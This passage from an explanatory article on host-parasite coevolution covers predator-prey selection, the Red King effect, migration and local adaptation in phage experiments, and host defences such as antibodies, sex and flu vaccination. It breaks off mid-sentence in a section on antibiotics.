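Stronger selection alone does not determine which species is ahead, so McLean and colleagues built a second model that includes a trait, running speed. Speeds vary within each species, and the faster animal wins every chase. The species are at parity when p = 0.5. Selection on both is strongest when their average speeds are equal, because a little extra speed then changes the most outcomes. If the predators' average is two standard deviations higher, they catch about 92% of the prey they attack, and a small gain in speed by either species changes the chance of a catch only 37% as much as at parity. The effect shrinks further as the gap widens, until prey far slower than their predators gain almost nothing from a little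 extra speed.

The gap between the species therefore often stops growing, and both go on getting faster at the same pace, with one permanently ahead. Measuring how quickly each is evolving would then give the same rate for both and would not show which one leads. McLean and colleagues found that either species can be ahead, and that it need not be the one with the shorter generations. Predators lead when prey greatly outnumber them, and prey lead when the numbers are closer.

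Predators could reach a success rate near 100%, but prey never reduced it to near zero, because predators that nearly always fail are under intense selection to improve.

The model leaves out any disadvantage of being fast and holds population sizes fixed. Still, McLean and colleagues cite studies of food webs in which traits for getting food typically evolved much faster than traits for avoiding being eaten, which is hard to reconcile with a general life-dinner rule.

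They suggest applying the same reasoning to parasites. Unlike a fox, which has less to lose than its prey, a parasite often has more to lose than its host. A parasite that fails to infect a host may leave no offspring, as in the A and B example, where an infected host lost only 5% of its young. Mild parasites should therefore be under stronger selection than their hosts in each generation. This would favour them even if both species bred at the same rate, so when a fast-breeding parasite is ahead, stronger selection may be part of the reason.

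### Why slow partners can gain

Slow evolution can even be an advantage when two species benefit each other. For example, some caterpillars feed ants a sugary secretion, and the ants protect them from predators. The two can still be in conflict over how much protection the ants provide for a given amount of secretion. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann argue that slow evolution can strengthen a species' bargaining position over how such gains are divided, because it limits the species' ability to change. They named this the Red King effect, in contrast to the Red Queen. The University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002) announced the finding.

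Their model of 2003 can be put in terms of ants and caterpillars that are each either demanding or generous. In this illustration, the ants' payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Generous caterpillars | Demanding caterpillars |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding ants | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Generous ants | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 2 |

A demanding animal does better than a generous one only if fewer than a third of its potential partners are demanding. Suppose the caterpillars evolve much faster than the ants, and half of the ants are demanding at the start. Generous caterpillars then do better than demanding ones and take over before the ants have changed much. Nearly every ant now meets a generous caterpillar, so demanding ants do best. The ants end up with 2 and the caterpillars with 1.

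The outcome depends on the fast species adapting to the slow one's current mix before that mix changes. This doesn't always favor the slow side. If only a fifth of the ants had been demanding at the start, demanding caterpillars would have taken over, and the ants would have ended up with a payoff of 1. When the speeds are very different, the slow side gets the better deal from two thirds of all possible starting mixes.

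That fraction depends on the payoffs. If two generous partners get 0.5 each rather than 1.5, being demanding is the better strategy until 60% of partners are demanding, and the slow side wins from only 40% of starting mixes. Veller and colleagues' general condition is that the slow side has the advantage when two generous partners each get more than 1, which is what the worse-off side gets in a settled arrangement.

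Other changes to the model can also reverse the effect. In *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (2015), Gao, Li and Wang made one species evolve at an eighth of the other's rate and had groups of individuals interact. The fast species gained more at first, but the slow species gained more once a shared reward for cooperation was large enough. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (2013) also finds that fast evolution can win in a mutualism when many individuals take part.

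The Red King effect concerns which arrangement the two species reach first, but over a longer time rare mutations can carry them from one arrangement to another. Veller and colleagues found that generation time has no effect on the long-run balance when mutations are rare. A fast-breeding species more often makes the change that completes an arrangement, but it also more often makes the change that breaks one, so the two effects cancel out.

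Damore and Gore (2011) explain in *A slowly evolving host moves first in symbiotic interactions* that the advantage of evolving slowly in a mutualism does not carry over to contests between enemies. They modeled hosts that each have their own population of symbionts (organisms that live closely with them, whether helpful or harmful). If the symbionts evolve much faster, the outcome is the same as in a game where the host moves first and the symbionts reply. In a mutualism, the host's move works like a firm opening offer that the symbionts do best to accept. But moving first is a disadvantage when parasites infect hosts by matching their type, because if the hosts are mostly A and change slowly, type a parasites spread and infect them.

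*Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations* (Frean and Abraham, 2004) describes a more extreme version among partners. In its model, the fast-adapting species becomes highly cooperative, while the slow one gives little in return. So although fast adaptation helps a parasite exploit its host, it can leave a cooperative microbe giving its host more than it gets back.

Real relationships can shift between mutualism and antagonism. *From friend to foe and back* models a host and a partner that may evolve towards either. Their relative speeds of evolution affect which outcome they reach from a given starting point, but not which outcomes are possible. Speed may therefore help determine whether two species become enemies.

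### What remains of the generation-time claim

If two parasites differ only in generation time, the one with shorter generations should be ahead of its host more of the time, provided that mutation or migration replaces the types it loses before it needs them again. When lost types are replaced that quickly, evolving slowly gives no advantage against an enemy, because the Red King effect, which favors the slower species, occurs between cooperating partners.

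But real parasites also differ in population size, in how often they meet their hosts, and in how much they lose when an infection fails, and each of these differences can outweigh generation time. *Reciprocal cross infection of sticklebacks with the diphyllobothriidean cestode Schistocephalus solidus* notes that some experiments found parasites doing better on local hosts, some found hosts better adapted to local parasites, and some found no difference. A meta-analysis of such experiments found that relative generation time did not explain a significant part of this variation.

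## Does migration put the parasite ahead?

The meta-analysis that found no significant effect of generation time did find an effect of migration. Parasites that moved between populations more readily than their hosts tended to do better on local hosts than on foreign ones. This may seem backwards, because parasites from other populations have adapted to different hosts, and their steady arrival ought to dilute the residents' adaptations to local hosts.

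In theory, migration can either help or hinder a parasite's adaptation to its local hosts. *Meta-analysis and research on host–parasite interactions* (Poulin and Forbes, 2012) describes two groups of models. In one, migrants bring new variants for local selection to act on. In the other, they swamp local selection and make all populations alike. Both can happen to the same parasite, depending on how many migrants there are.

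### Too few migrants and too many

In the example with A and B hosts, the parasites that bred ten times per host generation did very well until the hosts changed, but by then they had lost type b. Suppose those parasites live in a lake where 70% of the hosts are A, and a neighboring lake has 70% B hosts. Each lake has 10,000 parasites, and their offspring never switch type. After five host generations, the first lake changes to 70% B hosts and the second to 70% A. The hosts stay in their own lakes, but some of the parasites change lakes in each parasite generation.

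| Parasites that change lakes in each parasite generation | Home hosts infected just before the switch | Home hosts infected one host generation after it | Hosts from the other lake they would infect at that later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 67% | 33% |
| 10% | 64% | 64% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Parasites that never migrate end up with the wrong type for their local hosts. They infect only 30% of the hosts around them but would infect 70% of those in the other lake, so they are locally maladapted. Ten immigrants per parasite generation (0.1%) are enough to prevent this, because they keep a few type b parasites in the first lake while A hosts are common there.

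At 10% migration, the parasites also recover quickly, but they always do somewhat worse at home because so many of them have just come from a lake that favors the other type. Biologists call this swamping. At 50%, the two lakes share one well-mixed parasite population, half of each type, so migrants bring nothing that the residents lack. The parasites then infect half the hosts in either lake.

Experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* have produced both problems. In *Source-sink migration of natural enemies drives local maladaptation of victim populations*, bacteria that evolved without phages at 10°C became better at growing in the cold, but they improved less if they received immigrants from cultures at 28°C, the best temperature for the species. *Coevolving parasites enhance the diversity decreasing effect* (2011) describes a loss of variety. Bacteria evolved a wider range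 of colony shapes when phages were present, but movement between populations also reduced that range most when phages were present.

Immigrant parasites are useful in the two lakes only because the hosts there differ. If the hosts also mixed freely, both lakes would have the same most common host type, and the parasites in both would lose the same type at the same time. Host migration can also help the hosts, since an immigrant may carry a form of resistance that has died out locally. Which side leads should therefore depend on how much each migrates compared with the other.

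### Local adaptation as a covariance

Models usually treat local adaptation as a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high in the same places. Let h be the share of A hosts in a place and p the share of type a parasites there. Averaging the formula for infection between two host types and two parasite types over all places gives

mean infection at home = 1/2 + 2(h̄ − 1/2)(p̄ − 1/2) + 2 cov(h, p)

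where h̄ and p̄ are the averages of h and p over all places. The first two terms are the infection rate that would result if someone shuffled the parasites at random among the places. The last term is what the parasites gain by being at home, which is their local adaptation.

If the hosts are 70% A in one lake and 30% A in the other, and the parasites are 70% and 30% type a in the same lakes, the covariance is 0.04. The parasites infect 58% of the hosts at home and would infect 50% after shuffling. If both lakes instead have 70% A hosts and 70% type a parasites, the parasites still infect 58% of the hosts at home, so their lead is the same, but the covariance is zero. Heavy migration can therefore reduce the covariance to zero without removing the parasites' lead, though it can also remove the lead.

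*Local Adaptation and Gene-For-Gene Coevolution in a Metapopulation Model* (Gandon, Capowiez and colleagues, 1996) made the prediction that most later work has tested. Its model tracked population sizes and gene frequencies. Parasites were more likely to be adapted to their local hosts when they migrated more than the hosts did, and hosts had the advantage when they migrated more.

That model treated parasites rather like predators, with dead hosts turning directly into new parasites. Lion and Gandon, in *Evolution of spatially structured host–parasite interactions*, checked whether the prediction also holds in a more ordinary model of an epidemic. They simulated a grid of sites, each of them empty or occupied by one host, with two host types and two parasite types that had to match. Some infections and some newborn hosts went to a neighboring site, and the rest to a random site anywhere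 on the grid. Lion and Gandon measured local adaptation as

LA = 1/2 {[P(S₁I₁) − P(S₁)P(I₁)] + [P(S₂I₂) − P(S₂)P(I₂)]}

P(S₁I₁) is the chance that two neighboring sites hold an uninfected type 1 host and a host infected with type 1 parasites. P(S₁)P(I₁) is what that chance would be if hosts and infections were scattered independently over the grid. LA is therefore positive when parasites have suitable hosts in neighboring sites more often than they would by chance. As predicted, LA was positive when a larger share of infections than of newborn hosts travelled far, and negative when a smaller share did.

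In the simulations, local adaptation also did not fully predict how common infection was. Infection was least common when the hosts were locally adapted, but it was most common when both species travelled widely, rather than when the parasites were locally adapted. Wide travel is also when places differ least. A parasite that can reach uninfected hosts anywhere may spread very well without being specially suited to any of them.

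Equal migration should favor neither the parasite nor the host if both respond to it in the same way. They may respond differently, because a species that already has plenty of genetic variation gains less from immigrants than one that has little.

### Bacteria and phages in connected tubes

Wild parasites that travel a lot probably differ from sedentary ones in many other ways, such as population size. In the laboratory, researchers can change migration without changing the species. Andrew Morgan, Sylvain Gandon and Angus Buckling did this in 2005 with *P. fluorescens* and a phage. A student's account of the experiment, AA (2011) in *Genetics of Adaptation Graduate Seminar*, describes six populations, each with about 100 million bacteria and 100,000 phages, under five treatments. Nothing migrated in one treatment, only phages migrated in two, at 0.1% or 10%, and only bacteria migrated in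 the other two, at the same rates. But Vogwill (2009), in *The Ecology and Evolution of Host-Parasite Interactions in Spatially Structured Populations*, gives the range of migration rates as 1% to 10%.

Without migration, the phages were locally maladapted. When only phages migrated, they became locally adapted. When only bacteria migrated, the result was nearly the same as without migration.

Breeding speed cannot explain the reversal. *Differential impact of simultaneous migration on coevolving hosts and parasites* (Morgan, Brockhurst and colleagues, 2007) reports a minimum generation time of about 40 minutes for both the bacteria and the phages, and the treatments differed only in which organisms migrated. The phages became better matched to their local hosts because migration gave them access to variants from other tubes.

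One likely reason migration did so little for the bacteria is that they already had enough variation. In these cultures bacteria outnumber phages by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and their genome is more than 100 times as long, so resistance mutations should arise more easily than phage mutations that overcome them. Vogwill adds that weak selection held the bacteria back, because phages that had fallen behind put little pressure on them to improve. Morgan, Gandon and Buckling suggested that the phages were already so poorly adapted to their local hosts that migrating bacteria could not make this worse. All three reasons could apply at once, and Morgan and colleagues call the mechanism unclear.

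Many parasites travel in or on their hosts, so their migration rates are linked. Morgan and colleagues therefore moved bacteria and phages together. They started 18 cultures and transferred a sample of each to fresh food every two days. After six transfers, when the cultures had begun to differ, they seeded 108 new tubes, six from each culture. They arranged the tubes in groups of three and, before each of the next 12 transfers, exchanged 0%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 50% of the culture among the tubes in each group. At three points they tested ten bacterial colonies from one tube in each group against phages from the same tube.

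At that stage, phages and bacteria in this system are still in an arms race and show no local adaptation, so Morgan and colleagues used the bacteria's resistance to phages from the same tube to judge which side had gained. Resistance fell as migration rose (P = 0.015), so the phages benefited more. Almost all of the drop occurred between no migration and the lowest level tested, 0.01%, and resistance did not differ significantly among the five groups with migration, which ranged up to 50%.

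They also tested each group's bacteria against phages from all the other treatments, and each group's phages against bacteria from those treatments. In these tests, the amount of migration did matter. The bacteria resisted the widest range of phages when 1% migrated per transfer, and a narrower range at higher rates. The range of bacteria the phages could infect widened as migration rose to about 1%, then levelled off.

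Morgan and colleagues suspect that the bacteria lost variants they would have needed later. Bacteria that can resist many kinds of phage tend to grow more slowly. In an isolated tube, a clone with more resistance than it currently needs may persist until the phages catch up. With heavy migration, a faster-growing clone with just enough resistance for now can spread through every tube and displace it. The phages may have suffered less from this because they had fewer useful mutations competing at once.

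Vogwill let only the phages migrate and tested a wider range of rates. To keep the bacteria from migrating, he killed the phages in a sample of each culture with disinfectant and transferred each culture's bacteria separately. He then added back phages from the same tube and from a pool shared by three tubes, with the pool supplying 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 100% of the phages. He measured the speed of coevolution with time shifts of two transfers in each direction.

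Coevolution was fastest at a 1% migration rate. At that rate, the phages could infect the widest range of bacteria, and the bacteria could resist the widest range of phages, even though the bacteria never migrated. This supports the idea that the phages' lack of variation had been slowing evolution on both sides. Once immigrants supplied new variation, the phages put more pressure on the bacteria, which had enough variation of their own to respond. Part of the phages' gain therefore went into keeping up with more resistant bacteria rather than extending their lead.

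Two further experiments complicate the rule that the side that migrates more is locally adapted. Immigrant hosts can help parasites. Brockhurst, Buckling and colleagues (2007) found in *The impact of migration from parasite-free patches on antagonistic host-parasite coevolution* that bacteria arriving from places without phages increased the phages' evolutionary potential over a wide range of migration rates. These bacteria had not been under selection to resist phages, so they were probably easy to infect and allowed the phage population to grow.

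The routes that migrants take also matter. *How does spatial dispersal network affect the evolution of parasite local adaptation?* reports that phage migration always led to phages that could infect a wider range of bacteria, whatever the layout of the tubes. In some layouts, the phages' range became wider in some tubes than in others, so both local adaptation and local maladaptation appeared within the same set of tubes. According to Vogwill, one-way migration had this effect. A phage that can infect almost any of the bacteria will outdo resident phages with a narrower range, and those residents will look maladapted even if they have been improving steadily.

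### What the comparisons across species found

Phage experiments show that migration can change which side leads, but not how often it does so in nature. To find out, two research groups combined published cross-infection experiments on many species.

In *A synthesis of experimental work on parasite local adaptation*, Greischar and Koskella (2007) used 54 studies of 57 host-parasite systems to test whether parasites do better on local hosts if they disperse more, reproduce more often, or do more harm, as theory predicts. Local adaptation was significantly more common in parasites that migrated more than their hosts than in parasites with relatively low migration rates. Poulin and Forbes report that the analysis found no effect of generation time or virulence.

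Hoeksema and Forde (2008), in *A meta-analysis of factors affecting local adaptation between interacting species*, also looked at how researchers had designed the experiments. Their data covered 29 interactions, including worms in snails, bacteria on plants and ticks on birds, according to *When do species adapt to each other?*, a summary from NESCent, the research center that hosted the project. Some of the experiments were reciprocal, meaning that they tested every host population with every parasite population.

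In the reciprocal experiments, the relative gene flow of hosts and parasites was the strongest predictor of local adaptation. Parasites were significantly better adapted to local hosts only in the studies where they had more gene flow than the hosts. But when Hoeksema and Forde included the nonreciprocal experiments, none of the species traits explained a significant part of the variation.

Their 2007 conference talk, *The role of biology and biologists*, reported no significant effect of generation time, the distance between the populations, or how closely related host and parasite were.

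These results count against the idea that short generations reliably put parasites ahead, but they don't show that generation time has no effect. As Poulin and Forbes point out, a meta-analysis of a small sample can miss a real effect. If nearly every parasite in the sample breeds faster than its host, there are also few slower ones to compare them with. In Gandon and Michalakis's model, short generations help some parasites and harm others, so the effects could partly cancel out in an average over many species.

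The finding on migration is firmer, since both groups found it and experiments with phages support the mechanism. Poulin and Forbes seem to overstate the case, though, when they say the two meta-analyses resolved the debate over whether parasite gene flow helps or hinders local adaptation. The two groups drew on the same literature at about the same time, so they probably used many of the same experiments. Hoeksema and Forde's result also depends on excluding the nonreciprocal studies.

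Nonreciprocal studies are worth excluding because they don't test every parasite population on every host population, so differences in the hosts' general resistance add noise that could easily hide an effect of migration. Hoeksema and Forde found that these studies also reported less local adaptation overall, so the choice of design can change which side appears to be ahead, even for the same species. But only some of the 29 studies are reciprocal, and a comparison among so few leaves many other explanations possible.

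One such explanation is the number of host species that a parasite uses. *Host range and local parasite adaptation* (Lajeunesse and Forbes, 2002) compared 25 experiments on parasites with many host species and seven on parasites with few, and found that those with few were more likely to be locally adapted. Lajeunesse and Forbes suggest that diffuse selection makes parasites with many hosts lag behind them. If parasites with few hosts also migrate more relative to their hosts, some of the apparent effect of migration could be due to host range, or some of the apparent effect of host range could be due to migration. With only seven experiments on parasites with few hosts, it would be hard to separate the two.

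### Parasites that do worse at home

If migration matters as the theory predicts, parasites that travel less than their hosts should often be locally maladapted. Parasites usually travel at least as much as their hosts, since one migrating host can carry many of them, and some can also reach new places in a second host species. A blood parasite of lizards in the Canary Islands is an exception. Young lizards leave their birthplace soon after hatching, usually before they have picked up the local parasite. The parasite travels between lizards in a mite less than a millimeter long, which cannot get far without a lizard.

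In *Parasite local maladaptation in the Canarian lizard Gallotia galloti*, Oppliger, Vernet and Baez tested these parasites with lizards from two sites 20 km apart on Tenerife and a third on the island of Gomera. They took blood from infected adults at one of the Tenerife sites and gave it to 13 uninfected young lizards from each of the three sites. They also gave parasites from the other Tenerife site to eight young lizards from the first site, and parasites from Gomera to another eight. After 50 days they counted the infected red blood cells.

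Parasites from the main site infected significantly fewer cells in lizards from that site than in lizards from either of the other sites. Lizards from the main site also had fewer infected cells when given local parasites than when given foreign ones. The share of lizards that became infected did not vary significantly between groups.

This fits the prediction but does not establish it. Oppliger and colleagues ran out of terrariums, so they could not test the other two parasite populations on their own hosts. If the main site simply had resistant lizards and weak parasites, pairing them would give the lightest infections in the experiment, even if no parasite was specially matched or mismatched to its local host. However, wild lizards at all three sites were about equally likely to be infected (18% to 20%) and had similar numbers of parasites, which would be surprising if the hosts and parasites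 at one site were so unusual.

Oppliger and colleagues also inferred the migration rates from the animals' habits rather than measuring them. They expected almost no migration by either species for the island of Gomera, 30 km from Tenerife, so the theory's prediction is less definite there. They note that parasites can also do better on foreign hosts simply because the parasites lag behind their own hosts.

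They mention a clearer case from 1999, the anther-smut fungus, which infects the flowers of white campion. The fungus migrates less than the plant and is worse at infecting local plants than foreign ones. A gut parasite of bumblebees was also locally maladapted in an experiment over a large area. In contrast, Poulin and Forbes list a synthesis of 32 results on snails and parasitic worms, in which the worms were better at infecting local snails.

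A plant and its parasite can both be locally adapted, as the 2025 switchgrass trial reported for switchgrass and its rust fungus. This would be impossible if adaptation were measured by infection alone, because whatever the fungus gains at home the plant loses. But a plant's success also depends on climate and soil, so a northern switchgrass can be the best plant for a northern field and still suffer badly from the rust that lives there.

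Few field tests have measured both migration and infection. Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella (2015), in *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*, note that few diseases have extensive data both within and between host populations. Lion and Gandon warn against generalizing from a few phage experiments. Their warning is fair, since most of the controlled evidence on migration comes from one bacterium and one phage.

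Studies of wild phages suggest that mixing also matters outside the laboratory. Vogwill cites a study of soil in which phages were locally adapted to bacteria over distances of centimeters. In seawater, by contrast, researchers found that photosynthetic bacteria resisted most of the phages around them but were vulnerable to phages from other samples. Vogwill also writes that when people release bacteria into a place where none of the resident phages can infect them, phages that can do so soon arrive from elsewhere.

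## How do slow-breeding hosts hold their ground?

Oaks and people have survived even though microbes reproduce and evolve much faster than they do. An oak can live for several centuries, while the fungi and bacteria on its leaves go through many generations in a single summer. Mammals face the same imbalance. *Host-Pathogen Coevolution and the Emergence of Broadly Neutralizing Antibodies in Chronic Infections* estimates that pathogens (microbes that cause disease) can evolve about 10,000 times faster than people.

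Slow-breeding hosts appear to hold their ground partly because we see only the ones that parasites haven't driven extinct. But these surviving hosts also have defences that don't require them to breed faster, though all of these defences have drawbacks.

### Evolution inside one body

Humans and other vertebrates carry their own fast-evolving population of cells, called B cells. These white blood cells make antibodies, proteins that bind to a microbe and mark it for destruction. Each B cell makes one version of an antibody and displays it on its surface as a receptor.

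The body builds the receptor genes by joining pieces of DNA in many combinations, with random additions and deletions. This could produce about 10¹⁸ different receptors. A person has only about 10¹⁰ B cells, so at most one in a hundred million of the possible receptors exists in that person at any moment.

During an infection, B cells that bind the microbe at least weakly gather in clusters called germinal centers, each with perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 cells. As they divide, their receptor genes mutate at about one change per thousand DNA letters per division, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times the normal human rate. The mutating stretch is one or two thousand letters long, so each division brings one or two changes, most of which don't help. The cells compete for scarce pieces of the microbe and for survival signals from other immune cells, and those that bind best keep dividing. Repeated rounds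 of mutation and selection can make the binding 10 to 100 times stronger. Some of the resulting cells then release antibodies into the blood, and others become memory cells, which can respond quickly if the microbe returns.

This is mutation and selection, but each round takes one cell division rather than one human generation. For comparison, HIV picks up at most 0.1 to 0.2 mutations per generation across its whole genome. The immune system usually clears influenza within a week or two.

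*Host-Pathogen Coevolution and the Emergence of Broadly Neutralizing Antibodies in Chronic Infections* also models the contest in an infection that the body fails to clear. Let μₐ and μᵥ be the mutation rates of the antibodies and the virus, and sₐ and sᵥ the strength of selection on each, scaled to its population size. For the parts of the virus that are free to change, the long-run average binding simplifies to

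ε ≈ 2(sₐμₐ − sᵥμᵥ) / (μₐ + μᵥ)

ε is zero when binding is what random sequences would give. The antibodies are ahead when sₐμₐ is larger than sᵥμᵥ. If they mutate ten times as often as the virus, they stay ahead as long as selection on the virus is less than ten times as strong as selection on them. When the two products are equal, ε is zero whether both sides are evolving rapidly or neither is under selection.

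This defence has drawbacks. Receptors made largely at random include some that bind the body's own tissues, and the body has to destroy the cells that carry them. *Viral Escape from Neutralizing Antibodies in Early Subtype A HIV-1 Infection* (Murphy, Yue and colleagues, 2013) lists this destruction among the possible reasons why the most useful antibodies against HIV are slow to appear. The improved B cells also die with the host, so every child has to build up its own.

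Above all, the process needs time to start. According to the review *Adaptive Immunity to Hepatitis C Virus*, clearing the virus seems to require a fast, strong response against several targets at once, and people who develop lifelong infections are slow to produce effective antibodies.

### Antibodies and the virus of three months ago

In HIV infection, a fast immune response can come close to the virus without catching up. In *Characteristics of Envelope Genes in a Chinese Chronically HIV-1 Infected Patient*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2019) ran what amounts to a time-shift experiment with samples from one patient, who had caught HIV between 1992 and 1995 while selling blood plasma and had never taken drugs for it. They built test viruses with the outer proteins of the patient's HIV from four dates and mixed them with plasma from five dates. The table shows how many of the viruses the plasma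 neutralized, meaning that it cut infection of cells by at least half.

| Viruses from | Plasma from July 2005 | October 2005 | April 2006 | March 2008 | December 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| April 2006 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| March 2008 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| December 2009 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

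The last plasma sample neutralized all 19 of the earlier viruses but none of the seven from the day it was drawn. The antibodies were not far behind, as they could neutralize the viruses of July 2005 within three months. At every date, the patient's plasma also neutralized more than 95% of a standard panel of 25 viruses, so a doctor who looked only at the panel would have concluded that the immune system was winning.

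The patient also stayed fairly well for more than a decade and was considered a long-term non-progressor, someone whose HIV infection does not advance to AIDS in the usual time. So people whose antibodies lag behind the virus don't always become severely ill.

Murphy and colleagues followed the same contest between antibodies and HIV from its start in a Rwandan patient. Within two months of the first positive antibody test, the patient's plasma neutralized the virus that had started the infection, but the virus in the blood had already changed. Changing a single amino acid, a building block of proteins, at any of three positions was enough for the virus to escape. Plasma from month 16 neutralized all 22 viruses collected during the first ten months. *Antibody neutralization and escape by HIV-1* (2003) had found that under pressure from such antibodies, one resistant population after another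 completely replaced the vulnerable virus.

In these HIV patients, antibodies still neutralized old viruses, as they would in an arms race. In one hepatitis C patient, however, plasma from 1990 neutralized neither that year's virus nor the virus from 1977, when the illness began. Plasma from 1991 neutralized the 1990 virus but still not the 1977 one. Gandon and colleagues, who describe the case, compare it to fluctuating selection, in which defences against long-gone types disappear.

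The lag is common but not universal. In *Superinfection by Discordant Subtypes of HIV-1*, one patient's plasma, taken 77 months after the first sample, neutralized all five early viruses and all four later ones, but only weakly. *Host-Pathogen Coevolution and the Emergence of Broadly Neutralizing Antibodies in Chronic Infections* fitted its model to time-shift data from two HIV patients and found that virus and antibodies were under similar pressure to adapt in one patient, while the virus was adapting much more strongly in the other.

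These studies probably make the immune system look less effective than it is. Comparing a virus's early and late forms requires an infection that lasts for years, so the studies leave out people who cleared theirs. Any blood sample also contains only the viruses that the patient's antibodies have not yet eliminated.

### Variety and sex

Oaks and worms have no B cells. Much of their protection comes from differences between individuals, because a parasite that matches one host type often fails against another. Sex adds to these differences by mixing the genes of two parents. A fungus may adapt to one oak for three hundred years, but the oak's seedlings all differ from it genetically, so some of that adaptation may be useless against them.

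Sex can cut a population's potential growth by up to half, though, because half the young are males, which can't bear offspring. A mutant that fertilizes itself ought to take over unless sex brings some large advantage.

Morran, Schmidt and colleagues (2011), in *Running with the Red Queen: Host-parasite coevolution selects for biparental sex*, tested whether parasites could provide that advantage. They used the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has males and hermaphrodites. A hermaphrodite can fertilize itself (selfing) or mate with a male (outcrossing). They set up five populations that could only self, five that could only outcross, and five that could do either, and treated them all with a chemical that causes mutations to give them genetic variation. Each population then went through up to 30 generations under each of three conditions: without live parasites, with a fixed strain of the deadly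 bacterium *Serratia marcescens*, or with *Serratia* that could evolve. For the evolving strain, they grew each new batch from bacteria collected from worms that had died within 24 hours of exposure.

All the selfing worm populations that faced evolving bacteria died out within 20 generations, and no other population did. After ten generations, the selfing worms' death rate had already more than tripled.

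Among worms that could either self-fertilize or outcross, outcrossing rose from 20% to over 70% in the first eight generations, whether the bacteria were fixed or evolving. It then fell back to the level of worms without parasites when the strain was fixed, but stayed high to the end when the strain was evolving. After 30 generations, the worms facing the evolving strain died from their current bacteria at about the same rate as their ancestors had died from the original strain. The current bacteria killed more of the ancestors, so the worms had needed to improve just to keep their death rate steady.

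The selfing worms died out because they could not combine useful genes from different families, not because they bred more slowly than the others. Sex also needs genetic variation to be useful. Parrish, Penley and Morran (2016), in *The Integral Role of Genetic Variation in the Evolution of Outcrossing*, found that exposure to *Serratia* increased outcrossing in genetically variable worm populations but not in inbred ones.

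It is less clear how far this explains sex in nature. Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing*, started populations with about 950 worms that had to outcross and 50 that could self, and followed them for 24 generations with four strains of *Serratia*. Selfing spread wherever the bacteria were dead or kept from evolving, and also where they could evolve but were only mildly or moderately harmful. It stayed rare only with highly deadly strains that could evolve. The strain that Morran and colleagues used kills about 90% of worms, and many parasites in nature are much milder.

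Parasites can even select against sex. In *Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing*, Masri, Schulte and colleagues (2013) let the same worm species coevolve with a different bacterium in two experiments. Males became rarer in both, and they were at a direct disadvantage when parasites were present. Sex seems to be a good defence against a fast, very harmful enemy, but a weaker host could be better off not producing males that die first.

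### Resistance to many parasites, and putting up with them

A defence that works against many parasite types suits a slow host, because the host doesn't have to change each time a new type spreads. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* (Koskella and Parr, 2015) reports such resistance in bacteria from the leaves of eight horse chestnut trees near Oxford. Koskella and Parr took 96 bacterial samples from each tree in September and tested each sample against phages collected from all eight trees in June, July, August and September, a total of 24,576 pairings.

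The bacteria resisted phages from earlier months better than phages from September. It made no difference whether the earlier phages came from the same tree or another one, or from one month earlier or three. In a previous experiment, phages from these trees had been much more narrowly adapted, infecting bacteria from their own tree best. Leaf bacteria breed quickly, so the finding shows that general resistance occurs in nature, but not how much trees rely on it. Because resistance often harms bacteria in other ways, Koskella and Parr expect them to lose it when phages are absent.

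General resistance should last longest when it depends on something the parasite can't easily change. Some antibodies bind to parts of HIV that the virus needs to enter cells, and these broadly neutralizing antibodies work against many strains. According to Murphy and colleagues, antibodies with considerable breadth usually take two to three years to develop and occur in only 20% to 30% of infected people.

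Even then, HIV can adapt. Zhang and colleagues studied a patient who made an antibody similar to VRC01, a well-known broad antibody, and 25 of the 26 viruses they tested resisted VRC01. All 26 remained vulnerable to four other broad antibodies that bind elsewhere, which the patient showed no sign of making. HIV may be adapting in the same way across whole populations. *Evolution of HIV-1 envelope towards reduced neutralization sensitivity* compared recent American viruses with those of the 1980s and found that the recent ones were significantly harder to neutralize with 22 of 31 antibodies.

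A host can also tolerate parasites, which means limiting the damage they do without reducing their numbers. In the example with A and B hosts, the population lost 3.5% of its offspring when the parasites' lead was greatest. If each infected host evolved to lose only 1% of its offspring rather than 5%, the population would lose 0.7%, even with the parasites just as far ahead. Because tolerance doesn't prevent infection, parasites also gain nothing by evolving a way around it.

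The drawback of tolerance is that infected hosts stay alive and keep spreading the parasite. Sooty mangabeys, which are West African monkeys, carry large amounts of a relative of HIV but rarely become ill from it. Their virus crossed into humans, who tolerate it less well, and became HIV-2.

### The yearly race to update the flu vaccine

People have added a slower cycle of adaptation to the one inside the body. Influenza viruses change from year to year, and Gandon and colleagues note that antibody tests show the difference between two strains growing steadily with the time between them. Immunity from an old infection or vaccine therefore fits the current virus less and less well.

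Experts convened by the World Health Organization review the flu strains in circulation twice a year, in February for the next northern winter and in September for the next southern one. Manufacturers then need about six months, partly because they grow most of the vaccine virus in hens' eggs. Vaccination in the north usually starts in September or October, and the flu season tends to peak between December and February. Experts therefore choose the strains for the northern vaccine ten to twelve months before the peak.

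The experts' meeting lasts only a few days, so choosing the strain faster would barely shorten this cycle. Nearly all of the delay comes from making the vaccine and giving it to people, and the virus can change at any point during that process. In the winter of 2014–15, most H3N2 flu viruses in the United States differed from the strain chosen the previous February, and the vaccine gave little protection against them. Vaccination still helps in most years, but it requires a new vaccine and a new round of injections each year.

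### Holding the parasite back

Instead of speeding up its own response, a host can benefit from something that slows the parasite. Anzia and Rabajante (2018), in *Antibiotic-driven escape of host in a parasite-induced Red Queen dynamics*, explored this in a mathematical model of two host types and their matching parasites, which cycle endlessly without treatment. Anzia and Rabajante then added an antibiotic that reduces the parasites' reproduction. For each parasite,

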